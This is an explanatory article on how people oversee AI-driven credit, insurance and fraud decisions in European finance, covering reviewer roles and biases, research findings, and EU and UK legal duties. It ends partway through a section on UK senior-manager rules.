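# Human oversight of AI decisions in financial services: skills, roles and customer involvement

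## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI decision in a bank or an insurer?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system or review its outputs, and can change, stop or reverse what it does. Banks and insurers rely on human oversight because they use AI in decisions that matter to their customers, such as who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which payments to block. Most overseers did not build the system. Two invented cases show when they get involved.

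A self-employed decorator asks her bank for £8,000 to buy a van. The bank's software collects her credit file and a year of account transactions and passes them to a scoring model, which estimates a 9% chance that she will fall behind on the repayments. The bank has set the software to approve applications below 5%, refuse those above 12% and send the rest to a lending officer. The officer sees the 9% estimate, with a note that irregular income raised it, and can ask for her invoices, approve the loan, offer a smaller one or refuse. If the estimate had been 13%, the software would have refused the loan without anyone at the bank reading her application.

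A householder claims £4,200 from his insurer after a leak ruins his kitchen floor. His plumber's report says that a joint failed overnight, which the policy covers. A language-model tool summarises the report in four lines for the claims handler, but the summary describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes, and the handler's screen shows a recommendation to refuse the claim. The handler can discover the error only by opening the report, and can then pay the claim.

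The officer and the handler are both reviewers, members of staff who look at an individual output before or after it takes effect. Each is also a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a decision that a system has wholly or partly prepared. If the handler pays, that is an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. It is a selective override because the handler had a specific sign that the system was wrong in this case. People who are not reviewers can also change results. Someone at the bank chose 5% and 12%, and changing those numbers would change the outcome for many applicants whom no reviewer meets.

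### What the systems do

In credit, a system estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender uses the estimate to accept, refuse or price the loan. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to take on a risk and on what terms, and in pricing it sets the premium. Claims systems sort incoming claims, read documents, estimate repair costs and recommend payment, refusal or further enquiry. Fraud systems look for unusual patterns in payments and claims, and they often act before anyone looks, because a card payment goes through in seconds.

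Human oversight is harder to define for financial advice. A bank may run its own chatbot or give its advisers a tool that drafts recommendations, and either way its staff can check the output. Many customers instead use a general-purpose chatbot, where no bank employee is involved. This worries the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of how financial firms treat their customers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with little investing experience have used AI to help with their investments, yet only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on such a tool's answers.

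Different kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong in different ways. A scoring model is a formula, fitted by a computer to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into a number. The most common type in UK finance is gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Gradient boosting models made up 32% of all reported uses in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. A score can be wrong because the past cases were unlike the new one, or because the data about the customer are wrong.

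A fixed rule system applies rules that a person wrote, such as "send any claim above £1,000 to a handler". It does not learn, and it fails on cases the rule's writer did not foresee. A language-model tool produces text, such as a summary, a draft letter or an answer to a customer. Its typical fault is a fluent but false sentence, such as the one about the slow leak in the householder's file.

How a reviewer checks a result depends on the kind of software that produced it. A reviewer can read a rule and see whether it fits the case, but has to compare a gradient boosting model's score with the rest of the file, because nobody can read the model in the same way. To check a summary, the reviewer has to read the original document. One decision often involves several kinds of software. The decorator's loan, for example, went through a learned score and then fixed cut-offs.

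The mix of AI systems is also changing quickly. Generative AI, which includes language-model tools, accounts for 56% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The nearest figure for 2024 is 17%, but the earlier survey counted uses of "foundation models", a slightly different category.

### How many firms use AI

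In the latest edition of that survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that answered use AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Some of that rise is surely real, but Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the last two editions, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

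Other estimates are similar. Professional Paraplanner's *Government failure to manage AI risks exposes UK to ‘serious harm’* (2026) reported that the House of Commons Treasury Committee's January report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), drew on evidence that more than 75% of UK financial firms use AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of surveyed firms worldwide are adopting AI at some level.

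The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a much lower figure from an official survey in early 2025, in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Firm size probably explains much of the difference. The government's sample could include an estate agency with four staff, which the Bank's would not, and across the economy larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

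Insurers had the highest rate of any group in 2024, at 95%, but that represents 18 firms out of only 19 that responded.

None of these percentages measures how often AI helps to decide something about a customer, though the 2024 survey's breakdown by use comes closer. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that 41% of firms used AI to improve internal processes, 33% to fight fraud and 26% in customer support, but only 16% to assess credit risk, with a further 19% planning to. Many of the firms surveyed do not lend, so the share among lenders must be higher. Firms rated 16% of their AI uses as highly material, meaning they have a large effect on the business or its customers. These uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

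In 2024, firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and full autonomy in only 2%. The 2026 survey asked about AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions while people decide and carry them out, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a firm can truthfully report that a person makes the decision even if that person only clicks "agree".

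### Where a person can step in

Oversight can mean reviewing each case, monitoring the whole system, or re-examining a decision after a complaint. Firms call all three "human oversight", so the differences are easy to miss.

In case review, a person checks individual outputs, as with the decorator's loan. Reviewers see one file at a time, so they can miss errors that recur across files. Suppose the insurer's summary tool misreads the report template of one large plumbing company and recommends refusal for every customer who used that company. A dozen handlers will each see one or two of those claims, and no file on its own will look like part of a pattern.

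Somebody who monitors the system would have a better chance. They follow refusal rates, override rates and samples of errors across thousands of cases, and have the authority to move a cut-off, have the model corrected or switch it off. Monitoring would probably expose the template problem within weeks, but it would not help the customer whose claim the insurer refused on the first day.

Review after a complaint begins when a customer contests a decision by asking the firm to explain it, correct it or have a person look at it again. The customer often has information that the firm lacked, such as what a plumber told the householder. But this review covers only decisions that customers complain about, and they rarely complain when an insurer pays a claim it should have refused.

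*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, defines human oversight more narrowly. It means supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. That covers stepping in while the system runs, reversing a faulty decision and adjusting the system's settings, but not merely tracking performance. The FCA takes a broader view. Its examples of good practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises, include ongoing monitoring and clear escalation routes alongside "meaningful human oversight". It seems sensible to count monitoring as oversight when the people who watch the figures can also act on them.

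Many in the industry expect human oversight to shift from reviewing individual cases towards monitoring. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, records the view that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes a system may produce. Some members of the Bank's advisory group on AI made a similar point, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because an agent may take dozens of steps between points where a person could check it. But the roundtable participants represented firms that would save money by employing fewer reviewers. The 2026 survey also found that monitoring and periodic review after launch were significantly less common than human approval and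 checks before it, so firms would be relying on the part of oversight that fewer of them have in place.

### How decisions and reviewers go wrong

A wrongful approval is a case that the firm accepted but should have refused, such as a loan to someone who cannot repay. A wrongful rejection is a case that it should have accepted, such as a householder's valid claim. Firms find it much easier to learn from wrongful approvals, at least in lending. Bad loans show up in the arrears, but a good applicant whom the bank turned away leaves no repayment record, so the bank never finds out that she would have repaid.

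Reviewers have their own characteristic failings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when the handler reads "slow leak" and refuses the claim without opening the report. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when following it would give better results. For example, a lending officer who once saw the model make a silly mistake now ignores its scores, and more of his loans go bad than if he had followed them. Either failing can lead to wrong approvals, such as bad loans, and wrong refusals, such as the denial of valid claims.

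Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely when a system performs well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. It would be wrong to put this down to laziness. If nothing bad happens for a while, inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". A more accurate system can therefore leave its reviewers less able to catch the errors that remain.

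### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with power to affect the outcome ("causal power"), access to the relevant knowledge ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. Their argument is based on conceptual analysis, not experiments. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much of it a given job requires. The conditions can be used to find where a particular oversight arrangement fails.

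In another invented example, a claims handler has 60 files to clear in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes a file with no breaks. The system's recommendation is wrong in three of the 60.

The handler must have the **power to affect the outcome**. Her screen has a "pay instead" button, but if a team leader routinely reverses every such payment, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because pressing it doesn't change the outcome. If refusal letters go out at five o'clock whether or not she has reached the files, she also has no power over the claims she hasn't reached by then.

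**Access to the relevant knowledge.** She needs to know enough about the case, the system and her own options to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. For the householder's claim, she needs the plumber's report, the policy wording and some idea that the tool confuses slow leaks with sudden ones. She can read the summary in a minute, but a long report could take up the other seven minutes.

An explanation of which data or reasons produced an output may help. In 2024, 81% of the firms using AI had some method of producing one, most often a ranking of the inputs that weigh most in the model. Such a ranking would not show that the tool had misread a sentence. Her employer may not be able to tell her much more. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers.

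The order in which she sees things also matters. If she first reads a recommendation to refuse, she becomes more alert to evidence for refusal. Sterz and colleagues mention that showing reviewers the system's output only after they have formed their own view might help. That seems hard to fit into eight minutes.

The handler needs **self-control**, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which takes attention as well as will. By the fifty-second file, she may know she should open the report and still not do it. Tiredness can cause this, and so can monotony, since 57 of the day's 60 recommendations were right.

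She must have **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to do what the role is for, which here is catching mistakes that would harm customers or the insurer. She can fall short without malice. If her manager judges her on files closed, each report she opens counts against her, which conflicts with her job of catching mistakes. Making her answerable for her decisions could sharpen her attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding, even when they know that the system is wrong.

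The paper also argues that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. This is not a claim about law, which sets its own duties for staff and employers. On this account, if 60 files a day left the handler no realistic chance of learning what the plumber wrote, she was not morally responsible for the wrongful rejection. The responsibility lay with whoever set the target, if they knew what effect it would have and were free to set a lower one.

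## Who does the overseeing, and what can each of them see and change?

Several people usually share the oversight of a single decision, and each sees only part of it. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how banks in Germany divide this work when they decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The team of lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists wanted to find out what affects the people involved, and therefore the quality of the decisions.

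The team began with published research, then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, universities, consumer groups and other organisations. It then conducted 13 interviews with 19 experts, as some interviews included several people from one institution. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The other nine included people from debt counselling, Schufa, the credit reference agency that most German banks use, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. After each round, the team redrew its map of the process to show who does what and with which system.

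### How a German bank divides a lending decision

The bank's software combines its own records of the applicant, such as income, spending and account history, with an outside credit score. It then shows staff a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, in which case the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers further evidence and can decide largely independently of the system.

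Sources differ on how much an adviser can do about a green or red light. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the Berlin internet institute where most of the team work, front-desk staff see the scores but have no authority to decide clear cases, apart from occasional special solutions. The research paper, however, reports that advisers and especially analysts may depart from the recommendation. Practice probably varies between banks. Either way, analysts mostly see yellow cases, so if the system shows a red light for someone who could easily repay, an analyst will hear of it only if an adviser notices and speaks up.

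The systems followed if-then rules that managers had set and IT staff had built into the software, with no machine learning. Managers explained this to the researchers, yet even staff who worked closely with the system called it AI. This matters because somebody at the bank can say exactly which rule produced a red light, but an adviser who believes the system has learned from thousands of past borrowers may not bother to ask. Züger and colleagues found that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the software could do. HIIG also warns that staff who don't understand a system may question it too much.

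### Cases that did not fit the form

One banker described parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. He had never expected the bank to make such a loan, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process everything by hand. Parental leave typically lowers a family's income only for a limited time, which is hard to show on a form that asks for current income.

Another adviser was working with a couple. The husband had accepted a severance payment because he was close to retirement. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the payment would easily last until then. No rating system could take this into account. The software treated him as having no income, so it would always recommend refusal.

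In both cases the software applied its rules correctly, but the form left out the fact that mattered, and only someone who talked to the customers could have learned it. For this reason Züger and colleagues propose a "special case handling" role for people in the loop. Someone in this role can recognise when a case lies outside what the system can handle, and has the bank's permission to handle it another way. This differs from an override because the adviser may bypass the system before it recommends anything.

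The same freedom can hurt customers when staff don't use it selectively. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department would turn down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in that sector. A researcher told the team about lenders that refuse a loan when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything looks good on paper.

Incentives also affect whether staff use their formal permission to change a decision. An analyst whose bonus depends on the volume of loans may take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Staff who expect serious consequences for a single mistake will be slower to depart from a recommendation. These are reasonable inferences from interviews, but the researchers did not collect loan outcomes, so it is unknown whether the exceptions were repaid or whether the analysts did better than the traffic light would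 have done alone. Most of the people who praised human judgement were also describing their own profession.

### What the person is there to do

The German team started its description of these jobs from a list in *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). The paper names nine roles that a person might play in an automated decision, and one person can play several of them.

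| Role | What the person is there for |
|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, adapt the output to the situation or counter bias |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | To bear the liability or blame |
| Stand-in | To show that human values had a place in the process |
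| Friction | To slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | To keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | To help people use the system |

Firms and lawmakers often ask for a human in the loop without saying which of these roles they mean. A lending officer who signs 200 refusals a day without time to read them, for example, would fill the accountability role because the bank could blame her, but she wouldn't correct any mistakes. Crootof and colleagues therefore argue that lawmakers should regulate how the person and machine work together, rather than just require a person.

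Front-desk advisers in the German study mainly had interface and corrective roles. They helped customers enter their details properly and sometimes caught a poor recommendation. Risk analysts were harder to classify, because a yellow case gives them no recommendation to correct, and the resilience role normally begins only when the system breaks down. Züger and colleagues therefore widen the resilience role to include a planned handover when a working system cannot reach a reliable answer.

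They recommend this kind of handover for other difficult decisions, and it does direct human attention to cases the system marks as uncertain. But it would not have helped the man with the severance payment, because the software had no record of the fact that should have made his case uncertain. A bank that uses yellow lights to flag uncertain cases still needs advisers who can recognise when a red light is wrong.

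### What each role can see and change

The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, says in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that insurers should clearly define the roles of different staff and how they fit together. The table below does this for eleven common roles. Its rows on lending draw partly on the German study. There is less research on how insurance staff work with AI, so the rows on underwriters, claims handlers and fraud investigators describe a typical division of work, which will vary between firms. The last column lists errors that colleagues elsewhere in the firm would probably miss.

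| Role | What they see | What they can change | Errors they are best placed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-desk adviser | The customer, the application and the score or traffic light | Entries on the form; whether to seek manual handling | An important fact that the form has no room for |
| Risk analyst | The full file on an unclear loan, and any extra evidence | The decision on that loan | Accurate figures that give a false picture of the borrower |
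| Underwriter | One application for insurance, with the suggested price and terms | Whether to insure, and on what terms | An unusual risk that the model treats as an ordinary one |
| Claims handler | The claim, the policy and the original documents | Whether to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence | A summary that contradicts the document |
| Fraud investigator | Flagged payments or claims, and the results of enquiries | Whether to release, block or pursue them | An innocent explanation for a suspicious pattern |
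| Actuary | Premiums and claims costs for whole groups of customers | Pricing assumptions; advice on underwriting policy | A group whose premiums no longer match its claims |
| Model validator | The model's data, design and test results | Conditions on the model's use, or advice not to use it | A flaw in the testing that makes a weak model look good |
| Compliance officer | Legal duties, procedures and complaints | Procedures that break the rules | A system that works as intended but breaches a duty |
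| Internal auditor | Records and staffing in any department | Nothing directly; managers must respond to the findings | A check that exists only on paper |
| Senior manager | Summary figures, budgets and targets | Cut-offs, staffing and targets | A speed target that leaves no time for review |
| Board | Reports from managers and auditors | Strategy, the risk the firm accepts, senior appointments | Several tolerable risks that are too large together |

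Most of these people see only some of the cases, so they don't see certain errors. A fraud investigator reviews payments that the system has flagged. She can become very good at recognising false alarms and still never see the frauds that the system missed. The firm learns about those from customers who notice money missing. Similarly, if the software accepts ordinary applications by itself and refers only unusual ones, an underwriter doesn't see the applications it wrongly accepted.

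A model validator tests a model that they did not build. This is harder when the firm buys the model, because the supplier may refuse to reveal the training data or the design. EIOPA still holds the insurer responsible. It suggests outside audits, contract terms and the insurer's own testing to make up for the missing information.

Internal auditors have an unusual view because they also examine the overseers. In the German banks, their work included checking staffing levels, new products and compliance with the law. An auditor could find out that a claims handler has eight minutes for each file, which testing the model would not reveal. Only a senior manager could hire more handlers or lower the target. In some countries, that manager may be personally liable for failing to act.

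Boards depend most heavily on what other people choose to tell them. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), a response to a draft of the EIOPA opinion, suggests that boards should have to show how they are acquiring the skills to question AI projects. They could take training, recruit members with relevant experience or bring in outside advisers.

### Should actuaries have a larger part?

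The Actuarial Association of Europe also argues that its own members "may be well-suited" to AI oversight because they know about data analysis, risk management and regulation. Actuaries use statistics to set insurance prices and estimate what an insurer will pay in future claims. Some members doubted that insurers need a separate AI department, since actuaries, risk managers and compliance staff could do the work.

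The *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), a later paper from the Actuarial Association of Europe's AI working group, adds an argument about professional discipline. Actuaries must meet standards of education and conduct, keep their training up to date and answer to a professional body if they fall short. This seems to me the strongest part of the case.

 Many of the data scientists who build AI systems answer to no such body.

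The association has an interest in the answer, however, and neither document offers evidence that actuaries catch more errors than other people. Actuaries often build the pricing models that need checking, which makes their independence a problem. The association also wants regulators to confirm that generalised linear models, the formulas actuaries have long used for pricing, do not count as AI. These formulas are easier to explain than newer methods, but exempting them would spare actuaries some scrutiny of their own tools. Some scrutiny would remain, since insurance law, as EIOPA points out, requires proportionate controls on mathematical models whether or not they are AI.

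Actuaries also bring their own idea of fairness, which the Actuarial Association of Europe sums up as "equal risk, equal premium". An actuary would quickly notice a group that pays too much for the claims it makes. If a group pays more because it claims more, the actuary may see nothing wrong, while a consumer advocate might object that the group's members cannot help being a higher risk. Actuaries are a sensible choice for overseeing prices if someone else checks their models, but they have no obvious advantage in noticing that a tool has misread a plumber's report.

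### Why one reviewer cannot see a pattern

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

In real-time oversight, which includes case review, people can change or stop a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people monitor a model over days or weeks and respond by retraining it or changing how they use it. Model validators and actuaries do much of this work. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders a model retrained based on patients' reports. At a bank, customers' complaints could serve the same purpose.

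A calculation shows why the systemic layer is necessary. Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 300 loan applications a year, 6,000 in total, and one applicant in ten is on parental leave. The system normally recommends refusing 30% of applicants, but a fault in how it counts parental benefits makes it recommend refusing 40% of parents on leave.

Each reviewer sees about 30 of these parents a year. On average, the system would recommend refusing nine of them if it is sound and twelve if it has the fault. A reviewer could easily miss three extra recommendations spread over a year. Even if she kept count, she could not conclude much, because about one reviewer in six would see twelve or more by chance with a sound system.

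Someone who adds up all 20 caseloads sees 600 parents and about 240 recommendations to refuse, when 180 would be normal. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is less than one in a million. This person can notice the gap without having better judgement than the reviewers, because they have the totals.

The totals would not prove that the system is wrong, since parents on leave might really miss more payments. Reviewers would have to open a sample of the files to find out. Gaube and colleagues therefore want information to pass between layers. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same oddity should be able to report it to people who can check the figures and fix the model.

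Nobody can count parents on leave unless the bank records who is on leave, and this sort of fact was hard to record on the German forms. If a form has no field for it, the information reaches neither the scoring system nor the people who monitor the totals. Insurers have the same problem with race and other protected characteristics. EIOPA wants them to monitor outcomes regularly, using fairness measures among other things, but the Actuarial Association of Europe notes that bias is harder to detect when the data do not include those characteristics.

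More layers of oversight can also create gaps between them. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They also applied the framework to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to finance, and did not measure whether it reduced errors. The German banks had a related weakness, because no person or institution had a complete view of the lending process. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep the others informed.

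### What overseers want from their tools and jobs

People who move from doing a job to overseeing it may keep doing the old job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, saw this happen in four workshops with three people each. The participants were students and researchers in computer science or psychology, and all had experience of marking. Each group oversaw an AI system that had marked student tests. They received 41 answers to each of two exercises, with the AI's marks, and had 20 minutes to look for errors.

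Most participants began by re-marking every answer. That would have left less than 15 seconds for each one, and they came to find it inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to focus on answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected more AI errors, and on students at risk of failing. One participant looked for marks that the AI had wrongly given and felt bad about taking them away, while another in the same group tried to save students from failing unfairly and had a better experience.

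The participants wanted four things from an oversight job:

- a clear account of their role and responsibilities
- some insight into what the AI does well and badly, and how it reaches its results
- work that makes a meaningful difference
- contact with other overseers, with the students and even with the AI

They then designed screens on paper to meet these needs. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and several showed how confident the AI was in its marks. Two groups removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test because they felt tempted to mark everything again. One group added a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share strange answers. Some participants wanted the AI to look and behave like a coworker. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make people rely on it too much.

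The researchers combined these ideas with an established theory of job design to produce twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, feedback, control over how one works and a manageable workload. The evidence for these points is limited. Twelve people aged 20 to 32 took part, none of them was overseeing financial decisions, and the researchers did not test whether the new screens would help people find more errors.

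Some of the ideas would also need changing for a bank or an insurer. A firm that needs a person's decision on every referred loan cannot remove the buttons. Sorting cases by the system's confidence would help with yellow lights, but could push the man with the severance payment to the bottom of the queue. A place to share strange cases looks more promising and would cost little. If the dozen handlers who each saw one or two misread plumbing reports had compared notes, they might have found the fault before it appeared in anyone's figures.

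## What does the law ask of the overseers and their employers?

Most legal duties on human oversight fall on firms. If a claims handler refuses a valid claim because she had eight minutes to decide and no training, a regulator will normally pursue the insurer. The main exceptions are in the UK, where senior managers, and to a lesser degree ordinary staff, have duties of their own. Some rules are binding law and others are only regulators' expectations. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, do not apply until December 2027.

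### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has strict oversight rules for "high-risk" systems. In lending and insurance, its Annex III lists two such uses: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list leaves out much of what banks and insurers do with AI.

| Use of AI | High-risk under Annex III? |
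|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for a loan | Yes, including a self-employed person such as the decorator |
| Scoring a limited company | No, because the entry covers only natural persons |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, because the credit entry makes an exception for it |
| Pricing life or health insurance for an individual | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Recommending whether to pay a private insurance claim | No |

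These rules therefore don't cover the householder's claim for his kitchen floor. Systems that only carry out rules written by people are also exempt, because the Act's recitals exclude them from the definition of AI. The traffic lights in the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied are probably exempt for this reason, although the external credit score that feeds into them might still count as AI.

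For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
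- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Under Article 26, a bank that deploys a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use of the system if it appears to present a serious risk. Banks and insurers can meet the Act's separate duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules already set by financial services law. Before first using a system for either of the two listed purposes, they must also assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights and describe in the assessment how human oversight will work.

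These duties partly meet two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: power over the outcome and access to knowledge. "Support" might include enough time, but neither article sets a minimum. The articles also don't cover pay, so a bank could appoint a well-trained officer with full authority and still reward her for closing files quickly.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

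Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week before that date. According to its recitals, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.

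Some firms may have even longer because of a grace period in Article 111, whose scope the Omnibus also clarified, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a scoring model in mid-2027 might therefore not have to comply with Article 26 for years. It is unclear whether routinely retraining the model on new borrowers would count as a significant change.

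The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and has applied since February 2025. Firms originally had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support its development. The European Union argued that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and particularly burdened small ones. The guide to the amendments calls this a move from "a duty of result to a duty of effort", which exaggerates the change a little, since "to their best extent" never required a result. But an insurer could now more easily defend a training course that taught its claims handlers little.

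An amendment in the Omnibus could make bias easier to detect. Data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but the amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. Providers already had a similar permission.

### When a score is already a decision

EU data protection law already limits automated decisions, whether or not the software counts as AI. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the customer explicitly consents. In most of these cases, the firm must also let the customer ask for a human to intervene.

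In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for lenders to avoid these requirements by having an employee sign each refusal (SCHUFA, case C-634/21). A lender had turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving information about her from the credit agency Schufa. When she asked Schufa how it had calculated her score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which data it used and how it weighted each item. Schufa argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

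The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how Schufa had produced it.

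The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score from an outside agency. Its reasoning seems to apply equally to a bank whose officers nearly always follow the bank's own model, but the court did not have to decide that, and it did not define "draws strongly". The decision on the decorator's loan probably falls outside the ruling, because the officer could ask for her invoices and reach a different view. A red light that front-desk advisers have no authority to change is much closer to the SCHUFA case.

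A bank's override rate alone doesn't show whether its officers draw strongly on the model. If they depart from it in only one case out of 500, that suggests they do, but it could also mean that the model is accurate and that the officers checked each case and agreed. To tell the difference, the bank would need evidence of what its officers looked at.

### What EIOPA expects of insurers

EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025 covers European insurers' use of AI that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, including claims tools and the pricing of car and home insurance. EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors, and it interprets existing insurance law without adding new duties. An insurer cannot be fined for breaching the Opinion itself, but a supervisor can rely on it when judging whether the insurer has met its legal duty to govern itself properly.

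EIOPA expects insurers to oversee an AI system throughout its life, from design onwards, and to set out responsibilities in writing. The board remains responsible for how the insurer uses AI, and its members need to know enough about those uses and their risks to carry out that responsibility. Compliance staff and internal auditors check that the firm follows the law and its own policies. Staff should receive training that suits their roles, so a claims handler and a model validator would need different courses.

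These requirements are proportionate to the risk. An insurer should first assess how much harm a system could do and then choose its controls, so a tool for refusing claims needs closer oversight than one that sorts incoming post. The approach is sensible, but it leaves the first judgement to the insurer, which may underestimate the harm. EIOPA planned to wait two years after publishing the Opinion before examining how national supervisors were applying it, so there is little evidence yet of whether it has changed what insurers do.

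### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with rules that took effect in February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions without human involvement in most circumstances if they offer safeguards, including a way for the customer to contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, remain more tightly limited, which matters to life insurers.

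The Act also counts a decision as "solely" automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the firm reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as whether someone will repay.

The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had already described real involvement. Reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and consider all the available data and other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The ICO put this guidance under review when the 2025 Act passed, but the description fits the new wording well.

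On this standard, an officer who signs 200 refusals a day without time to read them would not be meaningfully involved. The handler with eight minutes a file is harder to classify. She has the authority to pay the householder's claim, but she only has time to read short reports, so her involvement might be meaningful only in those cases. UK law does not oblige the insurer to give her more time, because the insurer could instead treat the decisions as automated and offer the safeguards.

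### Senior managers and the FCA's examples

Britain has no separate AI rules for financial firms. Addleshaw Goddard explain that regulators consider AI to be covered by existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Mills Review, the FCA's 2026 study of AI in retail finance, left the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. In October 2026, the FCA's chief executive told the Treasury Committee that it was not seeking new powers over AI for now, Legal 500 reports.

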